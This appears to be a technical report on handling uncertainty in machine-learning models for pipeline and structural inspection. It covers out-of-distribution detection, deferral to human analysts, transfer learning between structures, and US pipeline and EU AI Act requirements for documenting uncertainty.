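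*Reconstruction error* is the difference between a signal and the copy rebuilt by an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a signal and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on familiar signals should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that a signal is unfamiliar. If the autoencoder is too flexible, it also rebuilds unfamiliar signals well, so the test misses them.

Each measure needs a limit, usually the 99th percentile of its values on familiar cases kept out of training, which rejects 1 percent of familiar inputs. This does not determine what share of unfamiliar inputs the test catches. Suppose 10,000 readings include 20 unfamiliar ones, and the test catches 16 of them and misses four. It also rejects about 100 familiar readings, so only 14 percent of the rejected readings are unfamiliar. A limit at the 99.9th percentile would reject only about ten familiar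 readings but would miss more of the unfamiliar ones.

Testing the limit on known kinds of unfamiliar data can make it seem more reliable than it is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, warns that models can do well on the kinds of unfamiliar data their developers anticipated and poorly on new kinds. It also describes a comparison of detectors added to trained models, in which no detector was best on every dataset and model.

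### The Bristol ensemble for ultrasonic inspection

In *Self- and Domain-Awareness for Machine Learning in NDE and SHM*, Fakih, Wilcox and colleagues at the University of Bristol combined an ensemble with a test for bad input data. They used 12,415 simulated ultrasonic echoes from corroded metal walls, varying the roughness of the corrosion and the average wall thickness. Their networks predicted the average thickness, between 5 and 16 mm, with a target error of at most 0.15 mm.

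One team trained 250 networks for each of 16 designs, 4,000 in total, with different random starting weights. Larger designs did better up to a certain size. Beyond that size, errors jumped for some designs, and performance differed sharply between two test sets that should have been equivalent. The team chose the best design below that size.

An ensemble of 14 networks met the target, and the error stopped falling beyond 50 to 100 networks. However, the team used the typical error to judge whether the target was met. If the typical error is just under 0.15 mm and errors are normally distributed, about a third of individual predictions are off by more than 0.15 mm.

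For the input test, the team used echoes from corrosion whose roughness and thickness lay outside the training range. When these were far enough outside the range, both the errors and the disagreement between networks were much higher. The team set a limit by eye, rejecting any input for which the networks' predictions had a standard deviation of 0.1 mm or more. Fourteen networks are probably too few for this test, because a standard deviation estimated from 14 values is uncertain by about 20 percent, so an input with a true spread of 0.1 mm would pass or fail largely by chance.

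Fakih and colleagues acknowledge that they have no robust way to set the limit. In practice, a developer would train on all available data and have no unfamiliar cases left to check the limit. One way around this is to train without the roughest corrosion, check whether the test rejects it, repeat this for other groups, and then train the final model on everything. The study also used only simulated echoes, and its unfamiliar cases came from the same simulation, so a loose probe or a crack would be a harder test.

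In an earlier Bristol study, *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning in Ultrasonic Crack Characterization*, Pyle and colleagues (2022) trained networks on simulated cracks that reach the pipe's surface, then tested them on real drilled holes and simulated cracks buried in the wall. Monte Carlo dropout barely separated these defects from the type of crack used in training, and deep ensembles did better.

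### Choices when the model is unsure

When an input is rejected, the operator has no usable prediction but must still decide what to do about the pipe. *A decision framework for selecting information-transfer strategies in population-based SHM* (Hughes, Poole and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes actions that change the structure, such as repairs, from those that change only what the owner knows, such as inspections.

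Restricting load or pressure reduces the risk immediately and requires no new information. The example pipe has a predicted failure pressure of 750 psi with a standard deviation of 73.5 psi. Lowering its pressure from 600 to 480 psi cuts the failure probability from 2.1 to 0.012 percent. If unfamiliar conditions have raised the true standard deviation to 120 psi, the same cut lowers the probability from 10.6 to 1.2 percent, which is still four times the 0.3 percent threshold. A restriction can therefore reduce the risk until an inspection takes place, but the inspection is still necessary.

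The operator can also use a conservative rule instead of the learned model, such as a standard strength formula with the safety margins that proved adequate in Chauhan and Brister's burst tests. A new inspection tool that undersizes defects would cause errors in the rule's results too.

Finally, the operator can collect labels, meaning true values, where they improve the model most. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) gives the rule of inspecting when the expected value of perfect information about the structure's condition exceeds the inspection cost, then retraining the model on the result. This rule considers only the decision at hand. If 20 defects share the same unfamiliar condition, excavating one also improves the estimates for the other 19, so the excavation is worth more than the rule implies. *Active learning for regression in engineering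 populations* (2024) points out that a monitoring system that passes up a label cannot get it later. For example, inspecting a bridge in spring does not reveal its condition during a January frost.

### A deferral example with too few analysts

*Deferral* means passing a case from the model to a person. Suppose an operator changes inspection contractors, and the input test rejects 100 defects (all numbers are invented). As in the earlier sensor example, a serious defect has a 10 percent chance of a $50 million rupture before the next inspection, other defects never rupture, and a dig costs $150,000. For $4,000, an analyst can study the raw signals and older surveys and classify defects with that sensor's accuracy, recognising 90 percent of serious defects and wrongly calling 5 percent of the others serious. The operator estimates the chance that each defect is serious from earlier digs on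 similar pipe, because the model's own estimate is in doubt.

| Chance of being serious | Defects | Best choice without a review | Saving per review, before the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Dig | $80,000 |
| 3% | 20 | Either | $124,000 |
| 1% | 30 | Leave | $36,000 |
| 0.3% | 40 | Leave | $6,000 |

Every review saves more than its fee, so an operator with enough analysts would defer all 100 defects to them and save about $4.2 million after fees. If the analysts have time for only 20 reviews, the savings depend on which defects they review first.

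| Order of review | Net saving |
|---|---|
| Largest saving first | $2.4 million |
| Most likely to be serious first | $2.0 million |
| As they arrive, in random order | $0.8 million |

Starting with the most suspicious defects is not the best order, because the operator would dig those up anyway.

Scarcity also changes the cost of a deferral. If a defect with a 1 percent chance takes the place of one with a 3 percent chance, the operator loses about $87,000, although the analyst's fee is still $4,000. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models backed by overloaded experts, also treats the cost of deferral as dependent on the experts' workload. The system in that study learns only from the cases it defers, and only after a delay.

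Letting cases wait for review can be better than deciding them without one. If the 10 percent rupture risk builds up evenly over five years, a defect with a 3 percent chance of being serious costs about $2,500 per month of waiting. A year's delay costs $30,000, much less than the $124,000 that the review saves. A temporary pressure restriction would further reduce the cost of waiting.

Rushing the analysts is a poor alternative. If tired analysts recognise only 70 percent of serious defects, the saving from reviewing a 3 percent defect falls from $124,000 to $95,000. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for fatigue by letting human accuracy vary with accumulated workload and by setting minimum and maximum workloads.

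### How people read an uncertain alarm

Deferral works only if the person has information the model lacks. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which displaying the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low. In pipeline work, an echo that the network classifies poorly may also be hard for the analyst to interpret. Deferring to someone with additional information, such as an older survey or a field gauge reading, is therefore better than deferring to someone who will look at only the same signal.

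The evidence on showing an AI's confidence is mixed. In the *Engaging with AI* (2025) experiment, displaying it made people more likely to follow the AI when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. The 2026 paper cites other work in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. It also cites a finding that people's acceptance depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the confidence the AI states. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) says researchers still poorly understand how people use prediction sets, and warns against choosing a coverage level from any single experiment.

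The best way to present a system's output may depend on how reliable the system is. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested plain alarms, alarms that show a likelihood, and automated decisions at three levels of reliability in a simulation of subway baggage checks. Showing a likelihood helped people override a less reliable system, but could make performance worse with a highly reliable one because it complicated the decision.

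False alarms generally make people less responsive, although results vary. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. Telling people how reliable a system is tends to help them rely on it appropriately, according to earlier research summarised in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of underwater mine detection.

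A pipeline operator may wait years to learn whether an alarm was right, or never find out, whereas baggage screeners and drivers often find out quickly. Operators therefore have little evidence of how accurate their alarms are. The owner can help by showing past results beside each alarm, for example "of the last 40 alarms like this, 6 were damage", and by sending every dig result back to the people who handled the alarm. Operators should also record why they override an alarm. At Marshall, staff attributed the leak alarms to vapor bubbles and restarted the pumps, and a written reason would have given a colleague something to challenge.

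### Borrowing data from other structures

Few structures have records of their own damage, so researchers try to reuse records from others. *Domain adaptation* adjusts the data so that a model trained on one structure's known damage works on another structure without labels. The simplest version, *normal-condition alignment*, matches the healthy readings:

z = (x − μ_t) / σ_t × σ_s + μ_s

A reading from a new structure can be converted to the scale of an old one by keeping it the same number of standard deviations from the mean of the healthy readings. For example, if the new bridge's healthy frequency readings average 3.20 Hz with a standard deviation of 0.04 Hz, a reading of 3.10 Hz is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. On an old bridge with a mean of 4.00 Hz and a standard deviation of 0.02 Hz, that corresponds to 3.95 Hz.

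Zhang and Liang (2025), in *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure*, reviewed 68 studies of vibration monitoring and found that domain adaptation has improved performance significantly across bridges, buildings and railways. In one study of concrete bridges, accuracy in telling damaged from healthy states rose from below 30 percent to above 90 percent. Other studies used it to keep a damage detector usable after two railway bridges were strengthened, or to transfer a model to a structure with a different sensor layout. Aligning data after a repair assumes that the repaired structure is healthy, so any remaining damage becomes part of the healthy baseline.

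The review also describes the main obstacles. Adaptation can make predictions worse (*negative transfer*), and there is no good measure of which structures are similar enough to share data. Many of the studies ignore uncertainty, so a transferred model may be accurate on average but lack a usable prediction interval.

Poole, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-informed transfer learning for SHM via feature selection*, looked for such a measure. They simulated 20 structures, each a chain of ten masses with different connections to the ground, and tried to locate damage on one using labels from another. With ten possible answers, guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

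| Method | Average accuracy over 342 transfers |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 10% |
| Normal-condition alignment | 45% |
| Alignment, using only vibration modes with similar shapes | 58% |
| The same, plus a method that guesses labels for the new structure and refines them | 61% |

Two common measures of similarity between unlabelled datasets barely predicted which transfers would work; their correlations with accuracy were 0.04 and −0.14. Similarity between the healthy structures' mode shapes had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy. Mode shapes are informative because they show where a structure bends most, and so where damage will change each frequency. Statistical similarity can mislead because two clusters of data may line up perfectly with their labels swapped, and without labels the owner cannot detect the swap. In a symmetric structure, for example, damage at the left end can look like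 damage at the right.

Poole and colleagues then tried two real helicopter blades, one metal and one composite, with small added masses standing in for damage. Without adaptation, a classifier trained on the metal blade was 15 percent accurate on the composite one. Alignment raised this to 71 percent, and adding a popular statistical method reduced it to 54 percent. Choosing similar modes gave 85 percent, and the label-guessing method raised it to 100 percent. That last step used readings from the composite blade in every damaged state, which the owner of a new structure would not have. The team also notes that real cracks grow differently in metal and composites.

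Accuracy alone does not show whether a transfer helps. Hughes, Delo and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the value of positive transfer*, score a correct prediction as +5, a false alarm as −10, damage in the wrong place as −5 and missed damage as −50. Suppose a model without transfer makes 70 correct predictions out of 100, with 25 false alarms and 5 wrong locations, for a score of 75. If a transfer raises the correct predictions to 80 but the errors are now 10 false alarms, 5 wrong locations and 5 cases of missed damage, the score falls to 25.

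One study used eight laboratory aircraft models, which allow 56 transfers from one model to another. A similarity score that gave equal weight to shape, scale, stiffness and density hardly correlated with transfer success. The weights that gave the best correlation were zero for shape and stiffness. Because these weights were chosen using the same 56 transfers, the improved correlation is weak evidence that the score would work for a ninth aircraft.

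A few labels from the new structure help a lot, but they leave the result uncertain. *Bridging Data Gaps in Structural Fragility Modeling through Transfer Learning* (2026) applied an existing model of hurricane damage to coastal bridges hit by Hurricane Katrina. The model ranked a failed bridge as more vulnerable than a surviving one 51 percent of the time, about the same as a coin toss. Reweighting and selecting the training data raised this to 72 percent. Only five bridges failed, so each has a fifth of the weight in that figure.

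Very different structures can sometimes share data through intermediate ones. In *Transfer learning via interpolating structures*, Dardeno, Hughes and colleagues (2026) transferred information between simplified models of a bridge and an aeroplane through a chain of computer models that gradually change from one to the other. Their results come only from simulations.

An owner with labelled damage from at least two structures can test a transfer before relying on it by hiding the labels of one and predicting them from the other. The 2023 framework by Hughes and colleagues uses many such tests to predict whether a transfer to a new structure will improve predictions. If the tests fail, or only one labelled structure exists, it is safer to use the new structure's own healthy data to detect changes and leave the diagnosis to inspectors. Even after a successful test, the intervals need to be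 recalibrated on the new structure. Its early readings will probably all be healthy, so they can show whether the model gives too many false alarms but not whether it would find damage.

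## Documenting uncertainty for owners and regulators

A failure probability of 2.1 percent means little to an insurer or a pipeline's next owner unless they know which errors the engineer included. US law has required gas pipeline operators to account for some of those errors since 2020.

### The US gas pipeline rule

On September 9, 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric gas line exploded in San Bruno, California, killing 8 people and destroying 38 homes. Investigators found that the company had based its safety programme on incomplete and inaccurate information about its own pipe. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2019), a rule that took effect on July 1, 2020, responded to the explosion, the 2011 Pipeline Safety Act, and a 2012 rupture in West Virginia that closed an interstate highway for 19 hours.

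The rule created section 192.712 of the federal regulations, which covers calculating the pressure at which a defect would fail. The current text is in *Transportation of Natural and Other Gas by Pipeline* on eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. Paragraph (e)(1) requires operators to "explicitly analyze and account for uncertainties" in inspection results, and lists nine items. Five describe the tool: its tolerance, its sizing accuracy, its location accuracy, the smallest defect it reports and its probability of detecting a defect. The others are the probability of identification (the chance that the tool labels a defect correctly), conservative rules for when neighbouring defects count as one, "anomaly findings", which the section does not define, and unity plots or an equivalent. Operators who have measured the defect directly are exempt, although field gauges also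 have errors. PHMSA amended the section in 2022 but did not change this paragraph, as an older copy on FindLaw confirms.

The list covers only uncertainties from the inspection. For dents, another paragraph adds material properties and model inaccuracies. For corrosion and cracks, operators must use accepted methods and conservative values for undocumented steel, but no paragraph requires them to estimate how wrong the strength model might be. In the running example, an operator could satisfy (e)(1) by including only the tool's 40 psi uncertainty and report a failure probability of 0.009 percent instead of 2.1 percent.

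The paragraph also does not prescribe a method or a coverage level. A stricter neighbouring section, on re-establishing a line's maximum pressure, requires operators to apply the most conservative limit of the tool's tolerance and to collect enough unity-plot points to check the tool at the confidence level in its specification.

### Oil pipelines and the 2026 proposal

Part 195 of the same regulations covers oil lines and imposes a weaker duty. According to eCFR, operators who use in-line inspection "must explicitly consider uncertainties in reported results", including tool tolerance, anomaly findings and unity plots.

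After the Marshall pipeline rupture, NTSB's nonbinding *Safety Recommendation* (2012) asked the Pipeline Research Council International, an industry research group, to review tool tolerance, probability of detection and probability of identification. The gas rule names all three terms, but the oil rule names only tool tolerance, which is odd because the Marshall pipeline carried oil.

In July 2026 PHMSA proposed common wording for both kinds of pipeline. It accepted comments until September 8 and had not published a final rule by early December, so the older texts still apply. A separate direct final rule, PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety*, only corrects and clarifies guidance for oil lines.

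| | Gas, in force | Oil, in force | Both, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Analyze and account for | Consider | Include |
| Items named | Nine | Three | Tool tolerance |
| Model error | Dents only | Not named | "Model accuracy" |
| Records of the analysis | 19 listed items, kept for the life of the pipe | No matching list | Gas: a general duty. Oil: enough to reproduce the analysis |

Adding model accuracy is the most useful change, but the wording is imprecise. Operators would have to include it "when identifying and characterizing the type and dimensions of anomalies". Read literally, that covers a model that sizes a defect but not the formula that converts the size into a failure pressure. PHMSA's commentary lists "model accuracies" without this limit, so the agency probably intends to cover both, and the final rule should include both explicitly.

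The proposal also shifts responsibility for the safety margin to operators. In 2022 PHMSA required immediate repair of cracks on gas lines when the predicted failure pressure was below 1.25 times the maximum operating pressure, because it worried that tool errors could use up a smaller margin. A federal court struck down the threshold in 2024 because PHMSA had not justified its costs. The proposed threshold is 1.1, and operators must allow for tool tolerance themselves. PHMSA argues that this rewards operators who use more precise tools, which is true if the stated tolerances are right. In Bubenik's review of 100 past inspections, the stated tolerances were clearly wrong in 40.

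For the example pipe, with its ratio of 1.25, the response now depends on which errors the operator lists. Suppose the operator subtracts an allowance from the predicted failure pressure at the usual 80 percent certainty, or 1.28 standard deviations. If the operator counts only the tool's 40 psi, the ratio falls to 1.16, which calls for a response within a year. With the full 73.5 psi, it falls to 1.09, which calls for an immediate response.

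A tolerance also needs a stated probability that the true value falls within it. PHMSA illustrates its margins with a line that has a maximum pressure of 1,000 psig and a predicted failure pressure of 1,390 psig. It says a tool inaccuracy of 10 percent puts the actual failure pressure between 1,251 and 1,529 psig, but it does not give the share of cases that fall in that range. If the share is 80 percent and errors are normally distributed, the chance that the line fails below 1,000 psig is 0.016 percent. If 10 percent is one standard deviation, the chance is 0.25 percent, about fifteen times higher.

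### Where a learned model fits

Neither the current section 192.712 nor the proposed one mentions machine learning. For corrosion on gas lines, an operator may replace the standard strength formulas with another method if it is equally conservative. To use a less conservative method, the operator must notify PHMSA in advance and include a comparison with a standard formula and all the burst tests used to qualify the method. According to PHMSA, oil operators must use one of the two standard formulas, so for now they can use a learned model to size defects or rank digs, but not to calculate the official failure pressure.

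This puts an accurate model at a disadvantage. The standard formulas usually underestimate a pipe's strength, as Chauhan and Brister's burst tests showed, so a model that is right on average will often predict higher failure pressures. PHMSA now proposes to stop accepting less conservative alternatives, except for Psqr, a probabilistic method for corrosion. Psqr generally gives higher failure pressures than the older formulas, and PHMSA would allow it with a higher threshold for immediate response, 1.25 on most lines. The example pipe, with a ratio of 1.25, would therefore need a response within a year if a standard formula had produced the ratio, and immediately if Psqr had. PHMSA has asked for evidence on whether Psqr needs the separate threshold.

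A developer can avoid the problem by submitting a low percentile of the predictive distribution instead of its mean. For the example pipe, the 10th percentile is 656 psi. The record then has to state the percentile so that no one subtracts the tolerance a second time.

Published methods also need testing. In 2020 the American Petroleum Institute issued API RP 1183, a recommended practice for assessing dents. Canada's energy regulator later found that the practice's quick screening methods could classify harmful dents as harmless, and the institute withdrew the relevant table. Other researchers found that the simpler fatigue methods often erred on the unsafe side by well over 100 percent. PHMSA's proposal would require the most detailed level of analysis for every dent.

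### Europe, nuclear power and voluntary guidance

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is also binding law. It classes AI safety components as high-risk if they are used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil pipelines and quay walls are not on that list, and it is debatable whether a bridge monitor falls under road traffic. The Act also exempts systems that do not materially influence a decision.

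Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk throughout the system's life and to test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. Under Article 15, the system must be appropriately accurate, and its instructions must state the accuracy and how the provider measured it. Neither article explicitly requires prediction intervals or calibration, so a requirement for calibrated uncertainty is at most implied. A vendor could probably comply by declaring a typical error of 0.5 mm, which does not show how large the worst errors could be.

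These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this group until December 2027 at the latest, so an owner should check the consolidated Act to see which date applies.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published a joint paper in 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It offers principles but does not set a required level of confidence. The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US standards institute NIST addresses uncertainty more directly and recommends reporting measures of it with performance results.

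Guidance becomes legally binding when a regulator writes it into a rule. US pipeline operators must follow API 1163, the inspection standard with the unity-plot test, because the pipeline regulations incorporate it. They must use the edition named in the rule, even if a newer one exists. The gas rules still cite the 2004 edition of one corrosion manual, though PHMSA proposes to move to the 2023 edition.

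### What the file should contain

The 19 items listed in the gas rule are a reasonable start for documenting uncertainty. They include the data, models, tolerances, safety factors and approval of a responsible manager. PHMSA proposes to delete the list because a general duty to keep records already covers it, but an operator loses nothing by continuing to use it. The list has no entry for where a calibration set came from or which inputs a model can handle, and records for a learned model need both. The table shows a completed record of this kind for the example pipe, with invented details where earlier sections gave none.

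| Entry | Example pipe | What a missing entry usually hides |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and threshold | Dig if the chance of a burst before the next inspection exceeds 0.3% | Someone chose the threshold after seeing the predictions |
| Errors counted and left out | Tool 40 psi, wall 30, strength model 50, interpolation 20. Misidentified defects left out | The total is the vendor's tolerance and nothing else |
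| Range of valid inputs | Defects up to 60% of the wall deep, steel up to grade X65, one type of tool | The model is extrapolating |
| Origin of the calibration set | 99 defects excavated under the normal dig rules, none at random | The cases overlap with the training data, or the model itself picked them |
| Test results | 84 of 100 pressures inside the 90% intervals, 12 of the 16 misses on the weak side | A group of pipes that failed, or several tests of which one went well |
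| Fallback action | Cut the pressure to 480 psi and send the case to an analyst | Staff use the prediction anyway |
| Triggers for retesting | New inspection contractor, new model version, repair, a fixed date | The model has changed since the tests |

Engineers are most likely to skip the entry for errors left out of the calculation, because it reads like an admission of fault. It is also the one entry an outsider can't reconstruct. They can recompute 2.1 percent from 750, 600 and 73.5 psi, but they can't tell from those numbers that the engineer ignored misidentified defects.

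The decision has to take test results into account. The 100 burst tests suggested that the example pipe's failure probability is about 6 percent, so a file that reports the tests and still quotes 2.1 percent is inconsistent. PHMSA's proposal gives operators two ways to set a temporary pressure. They can cut the operating pressure by 20 percent, to 480 psi here, or multiply the predicted failure pressure by the design factor, 0.72 for most oil lines, to get 540 psi. With the original error budget, both pressures bring the failure probability under the 0.3 percent threshold. With the error budget corrected to reflect the tests, 480 psi gives 0.14 percent, but 540 psi gives 1.2 percent, four times the threshold.

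Event triggers work only if somebody notices the event, so the file also needs a review date. The gas rule sets a sensible deadline for cracks. Operators must recalculate the remaining life before half of the last estimate has passed, so a 20-year estimate must be recalculated within ten years.

PHMSA's proposal for oil lines would require operators to keep, for the life of the pipeline, the records "necessary to reproduce" an analysis. For a strength formula, a page of inputs is enough. For a neural network, operators would need to keep the weights, the software version, the raw signal and, if the uncertainty estimate comes from random sampling, the random seed. The raw signal matters most because pipes outlast software, and a later engineer can run a different model on the same signal.

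### When the model comes from a vendor

Under the US rules, operators answer to the regulator and bear every duty quoted above. On gas lines, a subject matter expert must confirm the analysis and a responsible manager must approve it. The rules mention vendors mainly in describing how operators must handle inspection problems. If defects fall outside the tool's specification, the section on maximum pressure requires the operator to follow up with the inspection vendor through more digs or a new analysis of the data. Whether the operator can recover any money from the vendor depends on their contract.

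The current rule requires a review of the analysis, but PHMSA's proposal would require a qualified expert to perform it. If a vendor's neural network produces the failure pressure, it is unclear who performed the analysis. Instead of naming only the vendor, the operator should name a person who can explain how the model behaves on that kind of pipe.

Regulatory acceptance is less reassuring than it sounds. PHMSA, the U.S. pipeline safety regulator, says it cannot write proprietary software into its rules. For a proprietary model of a gas line's strength, "accepted" may mean only that one operator notified PHMSA of its procedure and PHMSA did not object.

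Under the EU AI Act, the provider, usually the vendor, has most of the duties for a high-risk system, while the owner who uses it must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. But an owner who substantially modifies the system takes on the provider's duties. Retraining a vendor's model on data from the owner's excavations might count as a substantial modification, so the owner should settle this before retraining.

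A fair contract divides responsibility according to what the vendor and the owner can each know. The vendor knows the training data, so it can answer for a claim such as "our 90 percent intervals contain 90 percent of true depths in clean pipe with this tool". The owner knows the pipe's history and what a rupture would cost, so it is responsible for determining whether the pipe is clean and for setting the threshold for action. The contract should state the coverage claim and the number and source of the cases behind it, require notice before the vendor changes the model, and give the owner the raw signals.

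Some vendors will not disclose their calibration data. The owner can still test the model by comparing its predictions with the results of the owner's own excavations. Until there are enough excavations to do this, the owner should record the vendor's uncertainty figure in the file as an untested claim.
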